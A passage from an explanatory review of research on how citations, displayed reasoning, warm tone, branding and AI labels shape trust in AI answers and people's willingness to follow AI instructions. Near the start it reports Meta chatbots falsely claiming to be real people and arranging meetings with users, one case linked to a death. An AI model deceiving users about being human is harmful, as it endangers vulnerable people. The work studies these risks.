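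It does point to people whom the experiments may miss. Reani and colleagues started with 1,430 people and removed 174 after attention checks. Such checks sensibly exclude careless answers, but they may also exclude people who are easily confused. A small average effect among the remaining participants therefore doesn't show that the effect would be small for someone in Wongbandue's condition. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford University worries that policymakers will concentrate on age limits, although vulnerable people include many adults.

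Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users they were real people. It said that Big sis Billie was not Kendall Jenner, the television personality and model who worked with Meta on an earlier version, and did not claim to be her. After Reuters asked about its internal rules for chatbots, Meta removed passages that permitted romantic role play with children. It kept those that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults, and Reuters found no rule against chatbots claiming to be real people. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie invited a Reuters reporter on a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

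## Do citations and visible reasoning raise trust when they prove nothing?

Unlike an avatar or a first name, a citation can be evidence if the source exists and supports the claim beside it, and the reader can check that it does. Suppose an assistant recommends a command for clearing a disk and cites a page about storage on Apple's support site. The page may be genuine and easy to open but only explain why disks fill up. A reader who runs the command because a numbered link follows it has used the citation as an incidental cue.

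Visible reasoning works in a similar way to citations. Many assistants show a summary of their "thinking" or a step-by-step rationale with an answer. A reader may follow the steps and find a mistake, or may just take their presence as a sign of care.

### Citations assigned at random

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a website ten questions of their own. The website passed the questions to ChatGPT and cut long replies to three sentences. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers. For some people these linked to the top Google results for ChatGPT's reply, and for others to pages found for somebody else's question. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

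Answers had a mean rating of 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between none and one was significant, but the difference between one and five wasn't. Citations added about 0.4 points, or less than a fifth of a standard deviation. This effect is less certain than reported, because the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people.

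Ding and colleagues say that trust rose even when the citations were random, but their figures support this only weakly. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, they found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. The remaining gain of about 0.13 points from random citations could easily be chance, and they report no direct test of it.

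The average gap of 0.27 between ratings for relevant and random citations is also suspicious. The two kinds of citation looked the same until a reader moved the mouse over a citation number to see its web address, and people did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (10%). For these checks to produce the gap, each look at a random link would have had to lower the rating by nearly three points. But the answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55, only slightly below answers with no citations. Most of the gap probably reflects chance differences between the two groups of people and their questions. If so, 0.4 is the better estimate of how much an unexamined citation number adds to the rating, although chance differences could have affected that figure too.

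Of the people who had citations to check, 42% looked at an address at least once, which counted as checking even if they didn't open the page. This included 58% of people with five citations and 25% of people with one, though people are also more likely to move the mouse over one of five numbers by accident. People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Checking may not have caused the lower ratings, since people who already doubted an answer had more reason to look, and Ding and colleagues favour this explanation. Seeing a random link did not significantly lower people's ratings of the chatbot's next few answers.

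### Broken links in Google's answers

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,927 people recruited to represent US adults. Participants read nine answers from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, on subjects such as vaccines, gun control and inflation. One group saw the answers with clickable references, and another saw the same wording without them. Participants rated each answer on accuracy, completeness and three other qualities, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a seven-point trust score.

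References raised trust by 0.09 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Li and Aral tested this by repeatedly reshuffling people among the groups and got a p-value of 0.03, so the effect is probably real, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. The gain was larger among people without a college degree and people who didn't work in technology.

For seven of the nine questions, Li and Aral also made a version of the answer with one bad reference. The link was broken in five of these and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Trust was 0.02 points lower with the bad reference, which was not a statistically significant difference. Given the margin of error, any real loss was probably no more than about 0.05 points.

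Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid or invented. This goes further than their test, because the other references in each answer still worked. An answer in which every link failed might earn less trust, at least from people who click. But few people seem to have clicked much. The group with references averaged only about a third of a click more per page than the group without, counting clicks on anything on the page.

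Google's answers to the other two questions needed no tampering because they already misused their sources. The answer about government policy to fight inflation included measures for fighting deflation, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Yet inflation was one of only three topics on which references significantly raised trust. With nine topics compared, chance may explain which three stood out. Still, the references raised trust in the inflation answer, even though the article's title should have alerted readers to the error.

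### Votes for answers with irrelevant citations

*Search Arena*, by Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), covers a less artificial setting. Visitors to a website put their own questions to two anonymous AI systems that could search the web, then voted for the answer they preferred. The site collected more than 12,000 votes in the spring of 2025. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each claim with the page cited for it and labelled the citation as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.

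Miroyan and colleagues then used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the chance that one answer beats another from the differences between them. For two answers that are otherwise equally good, it amounts to this:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × d))

Here d is how many standard deviations more of a feature the first answer has than the second, and β is the feature's weight. The weight was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. One standard deviation more of either would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

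The votes can't show whether people gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as relevant ones, because nobody varied the citations at random. Answers with irrelevant citations may have won for another reason, such as being fuller, and longer answers did win more often. The "irrelevant" label also covered loosely related pages and claims that went slightly beyond their source, which some readers may have found useful. People can also prefer an answer without trusting it more.

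### Is it reasonable to trust a cited answer?

Trusting cited answers may be a sound rule if assistants that search the web and cite sources give better answers than those that don't. Miroyan and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, hiding the citations so that they couldn't influence people's votes. People preferred the version with search for factual questions, but across all questions it won 143 votes and the version without search won 156, with 245 ties. So citations may well be a sign of a better answer to a factual question, even for someone who never opens them, but there is less reason to rely on them for other requests.

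The main Search Arena analysis can't separate trust in citations from this general tendency, but the other two experiments can. Li and Aral showed identical answers with and without references, and Ding and colleagues randomly chose who saw citations, so better answers can't explain the extra trust. The participants' trust could still have been reasonable, because they had no way to know that the researchers had broken the usual connection between citations and better answers, and a rule that served them well elsewhere would have led to the same ratings.

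As with domains, the rule is useful only if good answers have citations more often than bad ones do. If an assistant cites sources in every reply, its users have to look at the sources to tell good replies from bad ones. Citation accuracy also matters, and it varies between products and over time. Two of the nine Google answers that Li and Aral collected misused a source, but nine answers from January 2024 are a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026.

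Sources can also make people more careful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers. Participants in the *PaperTrail* study also reported less trust when they saw the evidence beside each claim. Citations may help most when the display makes unsupported claims obvious, though neither finding tests that directly.

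### Thinking on display

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested "thinking" that had no connection with the advice that followed. They had 234 people ask a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Two groups saw a panel of thinking for five seconds before the advice appeared, while a third saw none. One version promised empathy and the other promised expertise, for example by mentioning evidence-based strategies and psychological studies. A language model wrote the panel and the advice from separate instructions, and the instructions for the advice were the same for everyone.

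People who saw the expertise version gave the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 on a scale called "understanding and trust", compared with 61.7 for people who saw no thinking. But only one of the scale's four questions was about trust. The other three were about whether the chatbot had understood the person's goals, needs and intentions, and the displayed thinking may have raised those ratings simply by restating the person's problem. The two groups' ratings of the chatbot's competence, 5.58 and 5.19 out of 7, did not differ significantly. The empathy version made the chatbot seem warmer but didn't significantly raise its "understanding and trust" score.

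Some participants believed the panel. One wrote that it "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". The chatbot had consulted no extra sources for that person compared with the other participants.

### Sound reasoning and a confident tone

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied both the content and the presentation of rationales. They showed 68 people answers to six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Half the rationales contained a flaw. The flawed one about Miami placed the city in California but still correctly concluded that it was not on the West Coast. Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt about the reasoning.

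| Rationale | Trust in the information (1–5) | Share who accepted the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.09 | 94% |
| Flawed | 3.81 | 86% |
| Ends with certainty | 4.14 | 96% |
| No statement of certainty | 3.97 | 91% |
| Ends with doubt | 3.75 | 84% |

People responded to flaws in the content of the rationales. They responded at least as strongly to the closing sentence, which was only a matter of appearance because the researchers added it to sound and flawed rationales alike. The gap between certainty and doubt in the closing sentence was 0.39 points, compared with 0.28 between correct and flawed rationales. For trust in the information, the only significant differences between closing sentences involved doubt, so expressing doubt may lower trust more reliably than expressing certainty raises it.

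Sun and colleagues also varied whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay, or only when the reader clicked a button. This had no significant effect, but with about 23 people per format, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one. Every group had access to a rationale, so the experiment didn't test whether displaying reasoning raises trust. The questions were also easier to judge than most instructions, since many people know where Miami is but few know enough to check an explanation of a computer command.

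People miss many errors when the subject is less clear-cut. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people one AI-written moral judgment about a picture and a short text, with the reasoning for it. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% of people reported an error, compared with 66% when it included an invented detail and only 39% when a step was missing. The 39% probably overstates how many noticed the missing step, because 15.5% of people reported an error in reasoning that had none.

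Confident wording, with phrases such as "without doubt", lowered the share of people who reported an error to 40.5%, from 47% with neutral wording. Reported trust was 2.70 out of 7 in both cases, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown this effect. Confident wording may have made people read less carefully, or only made them less willing to say something was wrong. People who missed an error trusted the system nearly as much (3.12) as people who read sound reasoning (3.23).

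### Does visible reasoning make people accept wrong answers?

Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people spot wrong answers. They had 125 high-school graduates judge AI answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering), a summary of the trace, or an argument written afterwards.

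| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw a full trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points and of right answers by about 14. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so any difference smaller than about 14 points could be due to chance, including the apparent benefit of two-sided arguments.

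Their measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, has a similar problem. It was highest for people who saw no explanation (47.3%, compared with 41.9% for those who saw a trace). The experiment therefore doesn't show that visible reasoning misled people on average, though it was too small to rule out a modest harm.

The study does show that people can be mistaken about which explanations reveal how a system works. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Yet the arguments played no part in producing the answer, because a different model wrote them afterward. The traces came from the model that produced the answer, though researchers dispute how faithfully a trace reflects a model's inner workings.

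Finding a trace helpful was no guide to whether the answer was right, either. When people called a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgments were correct, compared with 67% when they called it unhelpful. Some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer, so these figures don't show that a convincing trace caused the mistakes.

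## When do people act on what an AI tells them?

Most of the experiments on avatars, citations and displayed reasoning measured how people rated an answer. An instruction does harm only when somebody carries it out, and what people say about their trust or caution may not predict whether they will. In the online bank study, for instance, few people said they ignored their security picture, but most logged in when it was missing.

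### What people say and what they do at a login page

*Tracking Risky Behavior On The Web* (Kelley and Bertenthal, 2015) compared people's knowledge of online security with their behaviour. The 173 participants saw a series of websites in a simulated browser and were asked to log in only if a site was secure. They earned a bonus that shrank as time passed. Afterwards they answered a survey about which security signs they used and how much they knew about subjects such as phishing and firewalls.

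A second paper, Kelley and Bertenthal's *Real-World Decision Making*, seems to cover the same participants. Participants logged in to 84% of encrypted sites and 61% of unencrypted ones, and to 85% of sites with the right domain and 65% of sites with a false one. Neither the signs they said they used nor their technical knowledge correlated with how often they logged in. In the 2015 paper, the 32 people who got at least 80% of the technical questions right judged 88% of the secure sites correctly, but only 59% of the insecure ones.

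The penalties explain some of this. Participants lost 20 seconds for wrongly leaving a secure site, but only 10 for wrongly logging in to an insecure one. Half the sites were secure, so someone who couldn't tell which were which should have logged in every time, and the experiment probably makes people look more careless than they are. But everyday incentives are often similar, because people lose time immediately when they refuse to continue, and most of the logins they meet are safe.

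The trust people report can also match what they do. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people had to find their way out of a virtual maze twice and could choose to use a robot guide. In two of the three versions, the robot guided them badly, either taking a long way round or stopping in a corner with no exit. Reported trust fell by 53% after bad guidance, and it correlated strongly with the decision to use the robot (0.745, where 1 is a perfect match between two yes-or-no answers). However, people were asked about their trust in that particular decision after they had made it, so some may have given whatever answer fit their choice.

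### A warm chatbot and a search button

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether people rely on wrong answers when they can easily check them. In the study, 199 people answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. Each question appeared with an answer from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Some people saw neutral answers, while others saw warm ones that gave the same information but began with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. People could click a button to search Google or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

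Many people still chose the chatbot's wrong answers, especially when it was warm. In the fitted models, a typical participant had about a 35% chance of choosing the neutral chatbot's wrong answer and a 53% chance of choosing the warm one's. For right answers, the chances were 75% and 85%. Yazan and colleagues stress the increase for wrong answers because it was statistically significant (p = 0.03), while the increase for right answers narrowly wasn't (p = 0.057). But the coefficients were similar, 0.72 for wrong answers and 0.66 for right ones, so the simplest interpretation is that warmth made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong.

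People differed greatly in how much they checked. Eighty-two opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no detectable effect on whether they checked it. The best predictor of checking was their general trust in chatbots. People with more trust were much less likely to open other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. People were somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but this mattered much less than trust.

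Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as something people had before the task, but they measured it afterwards. People who had checked and found several mistakes by the chatbot had good reason to report less trust. Checking may therefore have lowered trust, which would explain some of the relationship between the two.

People who checked more, by opening more ordinary web pages, were no more accurate. This was partly because the researchers had chosen the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer to each question, so people who searched would often have found the same mistake again. An attacker who manipulates search results can create the same problem for a reader who looks for a second opinion.

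The sample may not represent chatbot users in general. Most people who began the survey left when they learned that they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may be unusually relaxed about installing software. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. They did this to remove people who weren't trying, but they may also have removed some of the people who relied on the chatbot most.

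### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after watching it fail. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led each volunteer to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once the volunteer had shut the conference room door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

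All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it perform badly. The result for those 13 is still compatible with a true rate of following as low as 75%. In a further test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come. That group had only six people, according to slides by Wagner, one of the researchers (*Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*).

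*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that several participants said the robot seemed more legitimate because of its sign, which lit up during the evacuation. The sign was an incidental authenticity cue, since a label can't show that a robot knows the way out. But every robot had the sign, so the experiment can't show how many people would have followed one without it.

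There are several reasons to doubt that the volunteers trusted the robot as blindly as the result suggests:

- Following it wasn't clearly a mistake. The robot pointed to a real exit, and the way back led through smoke.
- Many volunteers may not have known that they had a choice. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, report that only a third noticed the doorway they had entered by. They think people concentrated on the robot and missed their surroundings.
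- Volunteers had already agreed to take part in a study. Washburn and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people who had agreed to a small request were twice as likely to agree to a large one.
- Some may not have felt in danger. Wagner's slides mention low scores for realism.

A larger experiment also supports the finding that people readily follow a robot in an alarm. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study with 112 people, and 95% followed a robot to a more distant and less familiar exit. Their summary doesn't mention any earlier mistakes by the robot, so the result doesn't support the claim that people overlook a robot's failures.

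Simulations suggest that people are less likely to follow a robot that has failed before. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes a virtual evacuation in which 75% of people followed a robot that offered to lead them out. The share fell to 60% if the robot had already made a mistake, 45% if a crowd was running the other way, and under 12% if both were true. Wagner says that attempts to confirm the simulations with physical experiments have had mixed results, and that people's recorded movements often conflict with their own accounts. Someone in a real fire is in danger, has less time to think about the robot's record than a person at a screen, and may have nobody else to ask.

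Someone reading an AI's instructions for fixing a full disk is more like the person at the screen, because they don't have to decide quickly. But they may never have seen the assistant fail, and there is no crowd running the other way.

### Do higher stakes make people more careful?

Booth and colleagues parked a robot outside locked student dormitories at Harvard and had it ask passers-by to let it in. These people didn't know they were in an experiment, so they hadn't already agreed to help. The university had received several bomb threats in the previous four years, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who follow residents inside. Fifteen individuals or groups mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and 13 of them let it in. Thinking of a danger evidently didn't stop most of them, though some may have been joking, or may have thought of a bomb only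 when the interviewer asked about their concerns.

People seem to hesitate to take actions they can't undo. Booth et al. and Washburn et al. both describe an earlier experiment by Salem et al., in which a robot made odd requests in a home. When the robot asked people to pour orange juice on a plant, 27 of 40 did. They complied about as often when the robot had been malfunctioning, but were less willing to do things that couldn't be undone. In Washburn et al.'s own study, nobody opened an emergency exit for a delivery robot in a library, but participants may not have understood the request, because the robot only stopped and beeped, or nudged the door.

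This kind of caution depends on recognizing the possible harm. Anyone can tell that orange juice may hurt a plant, but someone who can't read computer commands may not recognize one that clears a disk or steals passwords.

Experiments on medical and financial advice give little reason to think that people are careful enough when the subject is important. Yazan and colleagues summarise one from 2024 in which people with an AI system answered medical questions less accurately than people without one and checked their answers less. Searching the web narrowed the gap but did not close it. In another 2024 experiment, people followed AI advice that contradicted clear evidence, even though doing so had bad consequences for them and others. In a 2025 study of investment advice, users trusted an extroverted chatbot more even though its guidance was worse.

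Expertise helps people only with mistakes they know how to recognise. In Kelley and Bertenthal's experiment, people with more technical knowledge were 25 percentage points more accurate on sites with a false domain, but no better on sites that lacked encryption. In the chatbot study, people who knew terms such as "token" and "hallucination" were more often right when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check more than others. They may have been better at judging what they found.

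Making checking easier does not by itself get everyone to check. Yazan and colleagues put a search one click away, and about a third of their participants still never opened an ordinary web page. They had little reason to, because a right answer earned £0.10 and the study paid £12.50 an hour, which made a minute of their time worth about twice as much as a right answer. People with real money or data at risk might make more effort if they recognise the risk.

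### How to measure the effect of a cue

If a cue leads more people to follow instructions, that could be good or bad. They might be following more of the harmless instructions, more of the harmful ones, or more of both. Signal detection theory separates people's ability to tell the two kinds apart from their general readiness to comply. It uses two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

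H is the share of harmless instructions that people follow, and F is the share of harmful ones they follow. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is zero when people follow both kinds equally often, and it rises as they get better at telling the two apart. The criterion, c, is negative when people lean towards complying and positive when they lean towards refusing.

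In an invented example, people without a cue follow 80% of harmless instructions and 40% of harmful ones. The z values are 0.84 and −0.25, so d′ is about 1.10 and c is about −0.29. With the cue, they follow 90% and 60%, which gives z values of 1.28 and 0.25, so d′ is about 1.03 and c is about −0.77. The cue makes people much more willing to comply but no better at telling harmless instructions from harmful ones.

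The chatbot experiment shows almost the same pattern, with right and wrong answers in place of "harmless" and "harmful". The last two rows of the table use the unrounded typical chances from the fitted models.

| Condition | Followed when harmless or right | Followed when harmful or wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, no cue | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Invented example, cue | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
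| Neutral chatbot | 75% | 35% | 1.05 | −0.15 |
| Warm chatbot | 85% | 53% | 0.98 | −0.57 |

These values are rough because they come from two separate models and assume a participant with average trust and confidence. They still suggest that warmth mainly changed the criterion.

The padlock had a similar effect in Kelley and Bertenthal's 2015 analysis. It raised logins by 12 percentage points on sites with the right domain and by 16 points on sites with a false one. In a later paper, they found one exception on familiar sites, where the green indicator of an Extended Validation certificate made people more likely to log in to the real site and less likely to log in to the fake. Kelley and Bertenthal suspect that the indicator drew attention to the domain name, which was wrong on the fakes. A cue can improve d′ if it leads people to look at something that differs between safe and unsafe cases.

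Whether a shift in the criterion does more harm than good depends on how common harmful instructions are and how much damage they do. Suppose 1,000 people each read one instruction, and 20 of the instructions are harmful. In the invented example, the cue leads 98 more people to follow a harmless instruction and 4 more to follow a harmful one. The cue does more good than harm only if the harm from following a harmful instruction is less than about 25 times the benefit of following a harmless one. The harm from losing every saved password is surely more than 25 times the benefit of a tidy disk. If one instruction in five is harmful, the cue adds 80 harmless actions and 40 harmful ones, and it does more harm than good once the harm from each harmful action is more than twice the benefit of each harmless one.

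### An experiment on the domain itself

No published experiment seems to have compared how people respond to safe and unsafe AI instructions with and without a real provider's domain or logo. Incident reports don't provide this comparison either, because they mostly cover people whose machines were infected. The closest evidence comes from another part of Booth and colleagues' dormitory study. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let in the plain robot, but 16 of 21 let it in when it carried the branding of an invented delivery company called Robot Grub. The branded robot also carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery, so the branding may not explain the difference. The robot also made the same request every time, so the study can't show whether branding made people worse at telling good requests from bad ones.

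A better test could use a simulated computer inside a browser window. The researchers would tell participants that they were trying out help pages and ask them to free up some disk space. A search on the simulated computer would lead to a page of instructions in the layout of an AI chat. The researchers would randomly vary two things:

- **The source:** the address bar and logo would belong either to a real AI provider or to an unfamiliar site.
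- **The command:** it would either clear temporary files or fetch a program from an unrelated address.

Everything else on the page would stay the same. The harmful command would need a flaw that a knowledgeable reader could spot, such as the unrelated address. If nobody could tell the commands apart, d′ would be close to zero in every group, and the experiment couldn't show whether the domain made people less discerning.

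The commands would do nothing on a real computer. To give people something to lose, part of their payment could be held in an account on the simulated machine and appear to vanish if they ran the harmful command. The researchers would explain the deception afterwards and pay everyone in full. Participants should also be able to finish the task another way, for example by deleting files by hand. Otherwise, some would run the command only to complete the study.

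The main outcome would be whether people ran the command. The simulation could also record whether they looked anything up first. A question about trust at the end would show how closely their answers matched their actions. Each person should get only one command, because anyone who had just lost money would be wary of the next one.

If people behaved as in the invented example, a few hundred in each of the experiment's four groups would be enough to detect the change in c. Measuring the change in d′ to within 0.2 would take about 800 per group, or 3,200 in all. Separating the effect of the logo from that of the domain would take more groups.

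People would probably take more risks with a simulated computer than with their own, just as the role players in the 2007 bank study were less careful than customers using their own accounts. The share who ran the harmful command would be a poor estimate of how many would run it on their own computers. The difference in that share between people shown the real provider's domain and people shown the unfamiliar one should be more reliable, because both groups would know the computer wasn't theirs.

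## Do labels, disclaimers and warnings correct misplaced trust?

Every public Claude artifact carries the line "Content is user-generated and unverified." According to Huntress, Anthropic does not vet public artifacts beyond showing this disclaimer. In the July 2026 attack, an artifact imitated Anthropic's download page, and victims downloaded the file even though the disclaimer was accurate and on screen.

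The notice may still have deterred some people, since nobody counted those who read it and closed the page, and Huntress doesn't say whether the victims noticed it. Harmless artifacts carry the same line, so it can't help anyone tell a good artifact from a bad one. But these people were looking for an official download page, which would have no reason to be labeled unverified, so the line should have been enough to show them that this wasn't one. They would have had to notice it and then work out that "user-generated" meant "not from Anthropic".

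The clues on the fake ChatGPT outage notice were even harder to interpret. Maharaj points to two buttons above it, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT". Clicking "Show code" displayed the code someone had written to produce the notice. Neither button is a warning, and they help only readers who know that a real service notice wouldn't have them. Here too, there is no record of how many people the clues protected.

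### General disclaimers

In an experiment reported in *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 adults in Germany a chat in which an assistant called ChatAI answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half the participants also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot (p = 0.114) or how credible they found its answers (p = 0.152). The estimated reductions were about 0.14 and 0.12 standard deviations, and the experiment was too small to detect effects of that size reliably. People's existing attitude to chatbots mattered far more than the disclaimer.

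Inattention doesn't seem to explain this, because the results were much the same without the 55% of participants who failed a check on whether they remembered the information about data sources. Greussing and colleagues suspect that the wording was too general. I find that plausible for most "AI can make mistakes" disclaimers, because they are equally true of every answer. The chat in this experiment was also factually correct, so a large fall in trust would have been a bad outcome.

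Naming the source had a clearer effect in a second experiment, in which 1,059 people read equivalent sunscreen advice from either ChatAI or a human scientist. They rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11. The name "Apple Support" on a shared chat may have a similar effect, but the experiment didn't test company names or false names.

Chen, Lai and colleagues (*See, trust, and interact*, 2026) recorded where 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China, looked while reading social media posts. One group saw no labels, a second saw a short label on replies from AI bots and on AI-generated news images, and a third could also read a longer explanation.

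The short label raised trust in the bots and willingness to talk to them, but lowered trust in the news posts. The longer text, which told pupils to examine the images carefully, made them less willing to share the news. On the news posts, they also spent less time looking at the longer text than at the short label. With fewer than 20 pupils per group and many outcomes, any of these results could be due to chance. Still, the increase in trust in the bots suggests that people don't always read "AI" as a warning. Someone who trusts assistants for technical help may find the label reassuring.

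### Labels on AI-generated content

People often use an "AI-generated" label to judge whether something is true, and experiments disagree about how much it changes their minds.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label lowered an article's perceived accuracy among a representative sample of UK adults but had limited wider effects. Hedrih (2026), *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes a survey experiment on public policy messages with more than 1,500 Americans. Most participants believed the labels, but the messages still moved participants' views by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert. These findings are compatible because a reader can accept that an AI wrote an argument and still think it is good.

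Some people don't take in the label at all. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. People were bad at recalling where the picture came from, and many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Those who believed a picture was AI-generated rated the news outlet about 10 percentage points lower, even when the picture was real. Labels did little to correct these mistakes.

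Labels that lower belief help only if they do so mainly for false claims. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 1,354 people in the US and the EU judge 24 social media posts. Half the claims were true and half false, and half of each kind came with an AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on every AI image, and another saw labels of which a third were on the wrong images.

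Labels helped people judge false claims illustrated by AI images, raising correct judgments from 82.1% to 84.9%. But the fitted model's coefficients imply that labels lowered correct judgments of true claims with AI images from about 45% to 40%, and of false claims with human-made images from about 72% to 68%. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (d′ was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without), though this difference only just reached significance (p = 0.046).

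Participants seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. Whether that is a mistake outside the experiment depends on how often AI images accompany false claims. Höltervennhoff and colleagues deliberately made the use of AI images unrelated to whether the claims were true, and had to rewrite captions to get enough true claims with AI images. If most AI images in someone's feed illustrate false claims, judging claims by the label would be more accurate there than it was in the experiment.

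Lin and Zhang tested warning labels on science posts styled after the Chinese platform Weibo. A red notice that a post was AI-generated made true posts seem less credible and false posts seem more credible, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. A general suspicion of AI can't explain this, because it would have lowered the credibility of both. This was one experiment with eight posts, so it is weak evidence that labels would have the same effect elsewhere.

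All this is discouraging for someone about to run a command. An "AI-generated" label would have been accurate on many harmful chats, because the model wrote their text, but it would also have appeared on every harmless chat, so it wouldn't have helped the reader tell which were harmful.

### When unmarked items look verified

A platform that labels only some of its content changes how people see the rest. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem with warnings on false news. If fact-checkers mark some false headlines, a reader may conclude that the unmarked ones have passed a check.

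In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some people saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of the false headlines that carried it from 0.220 to 0.187, and raised the rating of the other false headlines from 0.220 to 0.229. Both effects are tiny, perhaps because the warning was easy to miss.

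In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. The tag was much more obvious this time, with the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. One group saw it on three-quarters of the false headlines. Another group saw the same tags and also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines.

| Headline | No tags anywhere | Only "FALSE" tags | Both kinds of tag |
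|---|---|---|---|
| False, tagged | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, untagged | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, untagged | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, tagged | – | – | 46.0% |

People's willingness to share untagged false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points, nearly half as much as their willingness to share tagged ones fell. In the group that saw only "FALSE" tags, 38.3% of people thought that fact-checkers had verified the untagged headlines, although the instructions said that some were unchecked. Adding "TRUE" tags cut this to 16.0% and removed the increase in sharing, but people then became less willing to share untagged true headlines.

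Pennycook and colleagues argue that a perfectly rational reader would show the same effect. A simplified version of their model, in which fact-checkers never make mistakes, is:

chance that an untagged headline is true = p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (1 − k)]

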